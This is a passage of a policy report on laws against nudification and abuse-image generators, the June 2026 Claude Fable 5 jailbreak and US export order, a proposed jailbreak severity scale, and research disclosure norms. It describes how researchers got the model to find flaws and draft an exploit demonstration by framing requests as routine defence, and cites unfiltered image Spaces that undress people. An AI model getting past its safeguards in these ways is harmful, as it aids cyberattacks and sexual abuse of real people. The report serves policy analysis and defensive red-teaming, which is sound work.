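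Safety testers need protection too, because checking whether a model can produce illegal images may mean producing some. The Act has defences for people investigating or preventing crime, for the intelligence agencies, and for Ofcom, the communications regulator. A minister can also make regulations that protect authorised testers. A government memorandum to the UK Parliament argues that without this protection, developers can't tell when their safeguards fail. In *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*, the Home Office minister Hanson (2025) proposed a testing defence that would also cover extreme pornography and non-consensual intimate images. Advance authorisation is more useful to a large developer or a government institute than to an outside researcher who wants to check a model quickly, without asking anyone.

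The offence was not yet in force in late August 2026, according to the official text of Part 5 of the Act. A minister chooses the start date, and none is known to have been announced. Until then, possessing or selling a generator is not an offence under this section, though anyone who trains one on abuse images already breaks the law by possessing those images.

Part 5 also extends an existing offence of possessing written guidance on child abuse to cover guidance on creating the images. The extension is not in force either, but it comes closest of any of these laws to banning a recipe. Lawmakers could hardly apply the same approach to safety removal in general, because a ban on possessing advice about removing a model's refusals would cover the research by Arditi and colleagues and much of the work that builds on it.

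### The nudification offence

Nudification tools turn a person's ordinary photograph into a fake nude. Under section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, in force since 29 June, it is a crime to make, adapt, supply or offer a tool for use in generating fake intimate images of people. For this offence, the Act sets a test of purpose, which is whether a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think the accused made or supplied the tool for that use. A seller whose advertisements promise to undress anyone therefore can't avoid liability by adding a disclaimer.

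Makers and suppliers have a defence if they prove they took all reasonable steps to prevent people from using the tool without the consent of the person shown. The maximum sentence is three years, and possessing the tool is not an offence. The milder treatment makes sense because adults, unlike children, can consent to such images. The Home Office published its guidance for police, *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026), only on 15 October, so it is too early to judge enforcement.

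Both offences exempt a host that did not know what a user had uploaded, as long as it removes the tool promptly after finding out. The exemption encourages hosts to act on reports, but it may also discourage them from searching their own sites, because a host that finds a banned tool has to remove it to keep the exemption. The exemption covers storing users' files, but it is less clear whether it protects a host that also runs the tool on its own computers.

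### The EU ban

The EU added its ban to the AI Act through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, published in July. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) quotes the text, which forbids anyone to put on the market, put into service or use an AI system that generates realistic intimate or sexually explicit images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. Another clause covers child sexual abuse material. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

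Under the deal that EU lawmakers reached in May, a provider may not market an AI system for the purpose of creating abuse imagery or nudified images, or market any system without reasonable measures to prevent their creation (Law Society of Ireland, *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps*, 2026). Michael McNamara, one of the members who steered the law through the European Parliament, called this an "outright ban" on nudification apps. For general image generators it is closer to a duty to take precautions, because they can stay on sale if their providers have adequate safeguards. Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, gives abuse detection as an example of a suitable measure.

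The ban applies to providers and to anyone who uses a system professionally. The AI Act generally exempts purely personal use, so national criminal law mainly covers cases like faking a picture of a classmate at home. The ban also applies to providers who give their software away, because the Act's exemption for free and open-source systems doesn't extend to prohibited practices.

It is harder to tell whether the new ban covers model files, because it applies to AI systems, which the Act distinguishes from models. A system usually has further parts, such as an interface. A nudification website is plainly a system, but a downloadable file of parameters may not be. Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*, points out that the tools need not be apps and are available upstream, on Hugging Face. That is a fair objection for files, but Hugging Face also has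 Spaces, web pages where visitors can run a model in their browser, and these look much more like systems.

The provider of a Space is probably the person who publishes it, rather than Hugging Face. The ban may still affect Hugging Face through the Digital Services Act, because a tool that breaches the AI Act presumably counts as illegal content. If Hugging Face ignored a clear report of such a Space, it could lose its protection from liability.

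Much of this depends on guidance that isn't final yet. The European Commission is taking comments on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026) ("EU bans AI apps that create sexual images without consent from today"). Before the law's final adoption, Lithuania's communications regulator told Tech Policy Press that it was still undecided how national authorities and the EU's AI Office would divide the work (*EU Lawmakers Move to Ban AI Nudifiers but Enforcement Remains Unclear*).

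### Payment firms and Civitai

Payment companies acted before most lawmakers did. 404 Media reported that Civitai mass-deleted models that imitated real people in May 2025, after pressure from payment processors. Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, found nearly 35,000 downloadable deepfake models, mostly on Civitai. The models had been downloaded almost 15 million times since November 2022.

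A payment firm doesn't have to prove what a model is for, and a site that depends on card payments has little choice but to comply. But this pressure is imprecise. Civitai's new rule covered likenesses of real people in general, so it also applied to models for satire or harmless pictures of celebrities. People whose lawful models disappeared could not appeal to the payment firms.

Civitai also gave uploaders a short period of notice. Users organised on Discord to save the models and reuploaded roughly 5,000 of them to Hugging Face. Notice is fair to people who want to keep their own work, but it gave everyone else time to copy it. The models were still there more than a week after 404 Media's report, according to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*.

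Pressure on a few companies could still achieve a lot. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) traces a disproportionate share of sexual AI video to a small number of models, whose altered versions circulate largely through a few sites, including Civitai.

### What researchers found on Hugging Face

In June 2026 the European non-profit AI Forensics gave the nine image-editing Spaces that Hugging Face ranked most relevant the same plain request to undress a woman in an AI-generated picture. Seven complied. The request included no jailbreak, so the result shows that safeguards were missing rather than weak. AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) reports that only 3% of the Spaces it audited showed any sign of checking their output. The audit covered nearly 500 Spaces, and none checked what users typed or uploaded, according to a letter to Hugging Face from Senator Margaret Hassan of the US Congress's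 Joint Economic Committee (2026).

To measure demand, AI Forensics published its own image-editing Spaces, which recorded requests but never produced a picture. They carried no label suggesting adult use. Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes* reports that they received 1,081 submissions within a week, 73% of them sexual. Of the sexual requests, 83% (roughly 650) sought to undress or otherwise sexualise somebody, almost always a woman, and 6.7% (about 50) involved a minor.

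These figures count requests, and people who got no picture may have tried again. Mainstream tools such as Gemini and ChatGPT refuse such requests, so Spaces may attract people those tools turned away. The 73% is therefore a poor estimate of how people use image editors in general, but it is good evidence that someone who publishes an unfiltered editor on Hugging Face should expect this use.

Hugging Face acknowledged a "gap" in how some developers adopt safeguards, but reportedly said that it could not technically filter prompts or scan outputs across the whole platform. On 5 August, AI Forensics announced a prototype that automatically tests Spaces and flags those able to produce such images. Testing an app once is much easier than checking everything its users do, so the prototype doesn't quite refute Hugging Face's claim. But it would let the company find the worst Spaces without reading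 anyone's prompts, which may be enough.

### Why a ban on the tool is easier here

Laws against sharing fake sexual images take effect only after somebody has made one. AlgorithmWatch (2026), a Berlin advocacy group, supported the EU ban partly because existing rules such as the Digital Services Act deal mainly with how the images spread. Some evidence suggests that such rules do too little. Shultz (2026), in *Who Gets Deepfaked?*, searched for deepfake pornography linked to 5,872 sitting members of national parliaments in the EU and found it for 138 women and nine men. Members in countries with specific deepfake laws were no less exposed. Shultz blames weak enforcement, though the images may also have been made before those laws or hosted abroad. More than a month after one large site was seized, Google searches still returned 47 records from it.

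A ban on the tool is also easier to justify when its output is illegal, because the ban disrupts little lawful use. A child-abuse image generator has no lawful use outside policing and testing. A nudification app has very little, since few people need software to make nude images of someone who has consented. Many of these products also advertise what they do, so a court does not have to infer their purpose.

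That last advantage disappears when the product looks innocent. Indicator's *Most faceswap apps in the Apple and Google stores* reports on a study of 155 apps that put one person's face on another's body and are marketed as a way to amuse friends. Of these, 109 could produce fake nudes, and another 16 refused only some attempts. A British prosecutor might struggle to show that a reasonable person would see a joke app as a nudification tool. The EU's requirement for safeguards fits these apps much better, and the fact that 30 passed suggests the requirement is practical.

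How people use a tool can sometimes show its purpose. If a developer changed nothing despite knowing that most people were using its neutrally labelled image editor to undress women, "all the circumstances" might well count against the developer. No court is known to have decided such a case.

### Applying the same tests to text models

If lawmakers applied these provisions to malicious code instead of images, the British test for child-abuse image generators would require a prosecutor to show that someone had made or adapted a model to produce such code. Most uncensored models would fall outside this test, because people who use Heretic adapt a model to stop refusing, which helps novelists as much as hackers. A model retrained to write ransomware would probably be covered, but companies may also want one to test their own defences. Attack code is also lawful to possess for many purposes,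 and antivirus researchers keep large collections of it, so a possession offence would require defenders to justify their ordinary work.

The reasonable-person test would work better against services such as Kriminal and Luciferus, whose sellers openly market to criminals. But those sellers could drop the criminal branding and offer the same model as merely "unrestricted", as Abliteration.ai legally does. The law would then mostly restrict advertising. This could still be useful, since beginners have to find a service before they can buy it, but it would do little about the free models on Hugging Face. Laws on hacking tools and copy protection also use purpose tests, and have similar trouble with products that have both good and bad uses.

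The EU's safeguards test would catch far more. An uncensored model would fail it almost by definition, whatever its maker intended. Base models not trained to refuse would also fail, and perhaps so would the official GLM-5.3, whose safeguards are weak. Developers of many general chatbots and document tools built on uncensored models would have to switch to another model, even if their tools had never harmed anyone.

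The same test could threaten open-weight models in general. If a safeguard counts as reasonable only when users can't remove it, hardly any capable open-weight model would pass. But accepting safeguards that anyone can strip out in ten minutes would mean the requirement achieves little after release. The EU already faces this problem with open-weight image generators, and the Commission will have to address it in its guidelines.

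A narrower rule might work for companies that run text models for customers. Lawmakers could list a few outputs with almost no lawful use, such as sexual material about children, and require those companies to block them. Abliteration.ai says its models already refuse to write descriptions of child sexual abuse, so the burden should be modest. The list would leave out most hacking requests because they have too many lawful uses.

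## The Claude Fable 5 jailbreak and the US export order of June 2026

Laws on abuse imagery restrict the people who make or supply a tool, but in June 2026 the US government responded to a jailbreak by restricting the model it worked on. Three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the Commerce Department ordered the company to keep foreigners from using it, and Anthropic switched it off for everyone for nearly three weeks. The order did nothing to stop the jailbreak from spreading, and attackers could probably have got the same help from weaker models. Anthropic later blocked the jailbreak, which caused some problems for ordinary programmers, and proposed a scale for judging how serious future jailbreaks are.

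### From release to shutdown

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5, for the general public, had the strongest safeguards the company had ever used. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organisations that defend software under a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) rates Mythos 5 above every other model, and all but the most skilled people, at finding and exploiting software flaws. The safeguards separating the two versions were therefore very important.

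People claimed to have broken Fable 5's safeguards almost immediately. ZeroFox recorded a forum member's claim, made a day after the release, to have extracted and bypassed the model's hidden instructions. Anthropic publishes such instructions itself and doesn't consider their extraction a security risk. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) maintained that every potential jailbreak disclosed to the company by then was either harmless or minor.

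The key finding came from researchers at Amazon, which sells access to Anthropic's models through its cloud service. They presented security work as routine defence, and Fable 5 did tasks that it refused when asked directly. The model found several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter in a call with the White House, according to Kahn (2026) in Fortune. It is unclear why Amazon tested the model or when it first told Anthropic.

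At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. Anthropic now had to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world, or face criminal and civil penalties, according to NewsTimes' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order also applied to foreigners living in the United States, including those who worked for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone but kept its older models available.

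On 26 June Lutnick let Mythos 5 return for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's foreign staff. Fable 5 remained unavailable. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and the public got Fable 5 back the next day.

### The government's concern and what it obtained

Lutnick's first letter gave no reason for the order. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the administration says Amazon raised concerns about jailbreaking and Anthropic failed to respond seriously. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, head of Commerce's export control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), gave a House committee a slightly different explanation. Kessler testified that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks, S&P Global (2026) reports. Asked whether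 BIS had done that evaluation, Kessler pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce body that tests AI models.

Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested Fable 5's safeguards before and after the fix and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". That is hard to reconcile with Kessler's answer, though strong safeguards can still have a flaw. The government doesn't appear to have published its evaluation, so outsiders can't tell what CAISI concluded about this flaw.

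Caution was reasonable. The researchers had shown the technique working on fairly simple flaws, but it might also have worked on harder ones, where the underlying model was far ahead of other tools. If the government had waited for proof of this, it might first have come from an attack. No official seems to have made this argument in public, and Anthropic says the technique exposed none of the abilities that set Mythos apart. The argument would also have justified a brief pause for testing much better than a worldwide licence requirement with no end date.

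In his letter of 26 June, Lutnick credits Anthropic with "significant progress" and mentions a commitment to work with the government on protocols, standards and releases. Anthropic's own list is more specific. The company promised designated officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, so they could test both before release. It also promised to notify the government of significant jailbreaks, share the safeguards it builds in response, and set aside computing power for government tests. But Anthropic describes the list as a mixture of existing work and new proposals, so we can't tell how much of it resulted from the order.

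The new safeguards probably mattered too. When Lutnick lifted the controls, the announcement referred to the risks "now presented" by the two models, as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

The government also gained leverage over other developers. An executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary scheme for developers to show a model to officials up to 30 days before release. Representative Ami Bera asked Kessler whether the government could compel the next company to come forward. Kessler replied that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the scheme. The scheme is still officially voluntary, but developers that have seen a competitor lose its best product overnight will probably feel less free to decline.

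### Weaker models and routine defence

Anthropic's main defence was that the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new. The company gave the same tasks to other models and found that many less capable ones, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. All eight models it tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5, which is much weaker than Fable 5, could also produce the same demonstration of an exploit. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a lot at stake, but anyone with the Amazon report and access to the models could repeat them.

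Anthropic also describes the work as routine defence, which is only partly right under its own rules. These sort security requests into four categories. Repairing simple or already identified flaws is benign, and finding flaws that other tools can find is "low-risk dual use". Fable 5 is supposed to refuse the other two categories, which are "high-risk dual use", such as developing exploits, and prohibited work, such as writing ransomware. Most of what the Amazon researchers obtained fits the first two categories, but the exploit demonstration seems to be high-risk dual use. So a safeguard did fail, even if it let very little through.

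Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, reviewed the Amazon report at Anthropic's request and believed she was the only outside expert who had read it. In her company's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that the researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. They also needed several manual steps to turn the model's output into working test scripts. If her account is complete, they did not show Fable 5 finding an unknown flaw in real software. Earlier press reports, as summarised in Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), were more alarming and described access to unrestricted abilities, including the discovery of unknown flaws.

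Moussouris goes further than Anthropic and denies that the researchers bypassed a safeguard. Defenders need a model that can repair faulty code, explain the repair and test it. The model can't repair a flaw without finding it, so anything that stops it from finding flaws also makes it worse at repairs. This argument is convincing for repairs, but less so for demonstrations of how to exploit a flaw, which defenders need less often.

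About 100 security professionals, from companies including Nvidia, Google and Sophos, signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. They accepted that models of this class are good at finding flaws and turning them into attacks, but argued that they are "not uniquely good" at it. Moussouris acknowledges that her colleagues had not read the Amazon report, so the letter is better evidence of what other models can do than of what the researchers found. The letter's argument is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's description of Mythos 5 as better than every other model. This disagreement matters less than it might, because both Anthropic and Moussouris say the jailbreak didn't unlock the strongest abilities.

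Some people suspected a political motive. Kahn cites an Axios report in which an unnamed source said that Anthropic's choice of Moussouris, whom the administration saw as a "radical Democrat", may have worsened tensions and triggered the order. The Department of War had also designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in February. One unnamed source is weak evidence of a motive, and Anthropic wasn't the only company under pressure, since OpenAI went through government reviews that it called unsustainable. But people are more likely to suspect a political motive when the government issues an order in a private letter without giving reasons.

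### Whether using a model counts as an export

Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, written before the letter became public, identified the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely legal basis. The Act lets Commerce privately tell a company that it needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. Commerce has regularly sent these "is-informed" letters to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese buyers, but it had never before used one to shut out every foreign national.

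Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, and the order did rest on that Act. Lutnick cited a provision for interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. He also cited a regulation meant to keep goods and technology from military intelligence services in certain countries, such as China and Russia. That regulation is a strange basis for an order that applied equally to Canadian civilians.

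Anthropic also probably isn't exporting anything when a foreigner uses its model. American rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. But people who use Fable 5 only exchange text with it and never receive its weights or code. Mayer Brown points out that BIS said in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software is not an export. Congress has also been considering a bill to let BIS regulate remote access, which would probably be unnecessary if BIS already could.

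The government could respond that enough access amounts to a transfer, because a rival can train its own model on another model's answers to a huge number of questions, a practice called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument weak because the rules don't treat the release of compiled software as a deemed export, even though a determined engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. The essay also notes an exception for software that is already widely disseminated. Anthropic might have relied on this exception, which would presumably protect many open-weight models too.

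Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its powers. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, so a court may never rule on that claim. The government can threaten to use the power again without knowing whether a court would uphold it.

BIS did not consult the State, Defense and Energy departments as it would for a licence application. Kessler said the law didn't require it to. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House committee, objected that officials increasingly make major policy through private letters to single companies. Like the government, Anthropic wants officials to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in statute, with clear rules and technical evidence.

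### The technique stayed legal to share

The order restricted access to two models but did not stop anyone from publishing, selling or using the jailbreak. Moussouris suggested a T-shirt with the researchers' request on the front and "this shirt is a munition" on the back. The idea came from a 1995 protest in which the cryptographer Adam Back put encryption code on a shirt to mock export rules that covered the code itself. The joke doesn't quite fit the 2026 order, because wearing Moussouris's shirt abroad would not have violated it.

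Switching off a model makes every jailbreak for it useless, however many people have a copy, but a patch from the developer can do nearly the same for one jailbreak while keeping the model available. The order also left people free to try the technique on other models, and Moussouris expected other leading models to find the same flaws. In a later article for Luta Security, she argued that the shutdown had inconvenienced Chinese developers who distil American models, but that they had carried on with GPT-5.5 and others. Meanwhile, the Glasswing partners went at least two weeks without a tool they had been using to protect software.

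A government can only use this measure against closed models. Commerce's choice of target also didn't match the strength of the models' safeguards. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research group FAR.AI, reports a test of how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the test, while the safeguards on Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be broken for under $300. Commerce doesn't appear to have sent a similar letter about Grok or Gemini. FAR.AI published these results in late July, after Anthropic's fix, so they don't show how Fable 5 compared on the day of the order. A model that withstands one test can also fail later. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* mentions a jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

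Anthropic warned that if one narrow jailbreak were grounds for recalling a model, no developer could release anything. This seems right, since every leading model has some narrow jailbreak. A workable rule would have to distinguish serious jailbreaks from trivial ones.

### What the fix cost

Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise the behaviour in the Amazon report, and says it blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic doesn't say how many more, so outsiders can't properly weigh this drawback. When the classifier blocks a request, the user gets a notice and an answer from Opus 4.8, which makes a false alarm less disruptive than a flat refusal would be.

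But Opus 4.8 is also one of the models that could find the flaws described in the report, so an attacker who triggers the new classifier may get much the same help from Opus 4.8. The fix would matter more if someone extended the technique to flaws that only Fable 5 could find. Even then, the 99% figure applies to the technique as the researchers described it, and rewording the prompts may restore some of its effect, as it did for older jailbreaks after OpenAI's 2023 update to GPT-3.5.

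Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour and that any attempt would weaken the model for defenders. The fix did stop the narrow technique, but it also weakened the model for defenders, as she had predicted. In July she argued that models limited in this way are more dangerous than models with no guardrails. That claim goes too far while blocked users can still turn to Opus 4.8, but her argument would be stronger if defenders had no good alternative.

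Fable 5's safety margin was already so wide that security professionals joked about it on launch day. The new classifier in effect widens it further, which blocks more attacks but also more legitimate work.

Monitoring conversations after the fact allows a different balance. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic staff describe a method they have used since June, in which Claude briefly assesses the safety of each conversation after it answers. On Fable 5, this method flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considers potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

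Even a 1% false-alarm rate is high when most users are harmless. If 1,000 of every million conversations are harmful, then at these rates the method would flag about 780 of them, along with nearly 10,000 harmless ones, or roughly 13 false alarms for each real case. Blocking that many people would be a serious nuisance, but flagging them for review mostly takes Anthropic's time. However, an attacker gets an answer before the review. Users also lose some privacy, because Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days so that it can investigate jailbreaks.

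### A scale for jailbreak severity

When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic argued that there was no agreed way for developers to decide which jailbreaks to fix first, or for governments to decide when to step in. It started work on a common framework with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, and soon published an early draft called the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale. According to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, the draft follows the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to rank ordinary software flaws.

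The scale has five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each level is supposed to be several times more serious than the one below. An assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes and adds up the scores to find its level.

| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Widely available tools, including weaker models, can do the same | The jailbreak greatly speeds up even experts |
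| Breadth | The technique works on only one flaw | It works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | An attack takes skilled prompting and many attempts | The jailbreak works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding the technique takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | The technique is public, or easy enough to find that it might as well be |

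The assessor scores capability gain first and, if it is zero, rates the jailbreak CJS-0 without scoring the other three axes. In Anthropic's Log4Shell example, a jailbreak that found the flaw in December 2021 would have provided a real capability gain, so the assessor would have scored the other axes and could have reached a serious level. Scanners now detect the flaw, so the same jailbreak would be rated CJS-0 today, even if it worked the first time and thousands of people had a copy.

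If a jailbreak offers some capability gain, public circulation raises its score. Its discoverability score is zero while a trusted researcher keeps it confidential and rises to the maximum once it is on an open forum. Putting it in a jailbreak kit could also raise its score for ease of weaponisation, because a buyer would need less skill. The capability gain shrinks as other tools catch up, so a jailbreak may be most dangerous soon after it leaks, which is when a quick patch is most useful.

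The total sets a minimum level, which assessors may raise but not lower. They may raise it, for instance, if the jailbreak has already revealed a critical and hard-to-find flaw in widely used software, or if the developer has no quick way to block the jailbreak. The rule makes it harder for a developer to explain away an awkward result, but only if somebody else checks the four scores behind the total. A new assessment can presumably still come out lower once other tools have improved, since the Log4Shell example depends on that.

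Based on Anthropic's test results, the Amazon technique would show no capability gain and rate CJS-0. That rating is convenient for Anthropic, which designed the scale, although Amazon is among the partners working on the framework. The scale wouldn't have settled the argument in June, because the two sides disagreed about capability gain itself. But if both had used it, Commerce would have had to name the capability that worried it.

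Other scoring methods can give different results. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* sets out a score from 0 to 10, 40% of which depends on how many developers and models a jailbreak affects. A jailbreak that works on every model could get a high 0DIN score and still be CJS-0, if it only produces information that people can easily get elsewhere. The 0DIN score is more useful for finding weaknesses shared across the industry, and the CJS scale for deciding whether one jailbreak is an emergency. The CJS scale covers only attacks on computers, so it would be little help in rating a jailbreak used to write scam messages or make sexual images.

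In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, proposed a similar system that grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). The idea therefore has support beyond Anthropic. But the Forum's system is also only a proposal, and by early December no other developer or government agency appeared to have formally adopted the CJS scale.

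## How researchers report and publish jailbreaks

Anthropic's severity scale gives a jailbreak a lower score while a trusted researcher keeps it confidential, so the score depends partly on what the finder does with it. The established practice in software security is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells whoever can fix the flaw, waits a fixed time and then publishes. This works fairly well for a jailbreak of one company's closed model, but it fails when the jailbreak affects many models or when nobody can patch the model. Researchers who try to follow this practice have little legal protection, and OpenAI's $50,000 reward for a jailbreak comes with a non-disclosure agreement.

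### The norm in software

A researcher who finds a flaw in a program normally reports it to the company responsible and keeps the details secret for an agreed period, usually 90 days. After that the researcher may publish. The deadline gives the company a reason to hurry, and publication helps other programmers avoid the same mistake.

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, explain why disclosing software flaws usually helps defenders more than attackers. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and users receive it automatically. Attackers might well have found the flaw anyway, so publication helps them less than it seems to. Anthropic cites the US government's view that responsible disclosure serves the national interest in the "vast majority of cases".

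Software companies don't always promptly fix the flaws that researchers report to them privately. Matthews (2026), in *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'*, reports that the security company Alt Security found dozens of flaws in software built around the Model Context Protocol, Anthropic's open standard for connecting AI assistants to other computer systems. Fixes existed for the five flaws that Alt Security had made public, but many of those it had reported privately had not been fixed. Researchers who follow the norm publish after a fix, which would produce this pattern even if publicity didn't help get flaws fixed.

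### Reporting, repairing and publishing a jailbreak

The first step is a private report, which works only if somebody reads it. Shen and colleagues wrote to four model developers in 2023, and only one had acknowledged the message by the time they submitted their paper. Anthropic has since opened a channel for reports of jailbreaks that get Fable 5 to help with cyberattacks, on HackerOne, a platform that handles such reports for many companies. Reports may still go unanswered. iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026) relays a researcher's complaint, published on 5 December, that the company doesn't answer emails about a jailbreak that still works. In July, the researcher and people from CERT, an American centre that coordinates reports of software flaws, had described several ways around Claude's safeguards. This is one person's account, and Anthropic may have read the emails without replying.

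The finder also has to decide whom to tell, because a jailbreak may work on several companies' models. If the finder tells only one developer and then publishes, the others learn about the jailbreak when attackers do. Telling all of them gives each a chance to prepare, but more people can then leak it, and the slowest company may delay publication. Software vendors face the same problem when many products share code, and centres such as CERT exist partly to manage it. AI developers have no equally established arrangement.

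It is also harder to tell, when the 90 days are up, whether the developer has fixed a jailbreak. A software patch removes a flaw, but a fix for a jailbreak usually only makes it work less often. Light rewording, for example, revived many of the jailbreaks that OpenAI's 2023 update had stopped. A researcher could reasonably publish wording that no longer works and still give attackers the idea behind it.

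For open-weight models, the waiting period loses most of its purpose because nobody can repair the copies that people have already downloaded. The developer can still use the time to improve its next model, and companies that run the current one for customers can add filters. Shevlane and Dafoe describe a similar case from 2003, when a computer security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key. There was no simple remedy short of replacing the locks, and locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible.

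### What researchers risk

The most likely penalty for testing a closed model is losing access to it. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) found in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that the major developers' terms of service forbade jailbreaking, with no clear exception for research. They knew of cases where OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney did so most often, and repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its image generator plagiarised other people's work. Replacing the accounts cost hundreds of dollars, and Midjourney also blocked credit cards and email addresses.

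Researchers depend on these accounts for their other work, so even a small chance of suspension matters. Some chose milder subjects or told only close colleagues what they had found. In the talk *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, Longpre said that people also worry about getting jobs at the companies they test.

Longpre and colleagues drew most of this evidence from informal conversations among themselves and with people they work with, and they withheld most details of the suspensions to protect people's identities. The evidence shows that suspensions happened, but not how common they were. Longpre and colleagues also say that OpenAI often enforced its rules loosely, but their conversations left out anyone the rules had scared away from the work.

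Researchers who test open-weight models don't risk having their accounts suspended, which is one reason so many tested Meta's Llama. But since Llama 3.2, Meta's policy has forbidden removing safety measures from its models, so researchers who do this may be breaking the terms even though they have no account to close.

Researchers also face a more remote threat from American law. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which Microsoft used against Storm-2139, lets companies sue people who access their systems without authorisation or exceed the access they were given. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people don't exceed their authorised access merely by using it for a forbidden purpose. That should help a researcher who types a jailbreak into their own account, though a developer could still argue that its filters close off part of the system. The Digital Millennium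 Copyright Act also lets companies sue people who get around technical locks, and US copyright officials have refused AI researchers an exemption.

OpenAI described unwelcome testing as hacking when it tried to get The New York Times's copyright lawsuit dismissed. The newspaper was an opponent in court, so this is weak evidence of how OpenAI would treat a university researcher. No AI developer appears to have sued anyone for jailbreaking a model in good faith, and account suspension is a more realistic risk.

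In 2022 the US Justice Department announced that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research. The policy covers testing for "a security flaw or vulnerability", and a model that explains how to make a weapon may not count as either. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal officer, said in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* that the policy doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research. HackerOne had asked the department for guidance on this. The policy also doesn't stop companies from suing.

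### The safe-harbour proposals

Longpre and colleagues asked developers for two promises. The first was a legal safe harbour: a company would not sue good-faith researchers and would treat their testing as authorised under computer-crime law. The second was a technical safe harbour: the company would try not to suspend researchers' accounts and would restore any it suspended by mistake. In return, researchers would report flaws promptly, keep them confidential for the agreed period, and avoid harming users or taking their data.

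One objection to protecting researchers is that criminals would claim to be researchers. Longpre and colleagues reply that protection would depend on conduct, which a court could judge afterwards, so somebody who sold a jailbreak instead of reporting it would get none. This is a good answer for lawsuits but a weaker one for blocking accounts, because a developer has to decide whether to block a suspicious user long before anyone can review the user's conduct.

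For accounts, they therefore suggest that universities or non-profits approve researchers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse. Or a developer could offer an appeal, ideally with independent review. Advance approval would work well for academics, but it would probably exclude many hobbyists, who find plenty of jailbreaks. Anyone could appeal, but an appeal helps only after the research has stopped.

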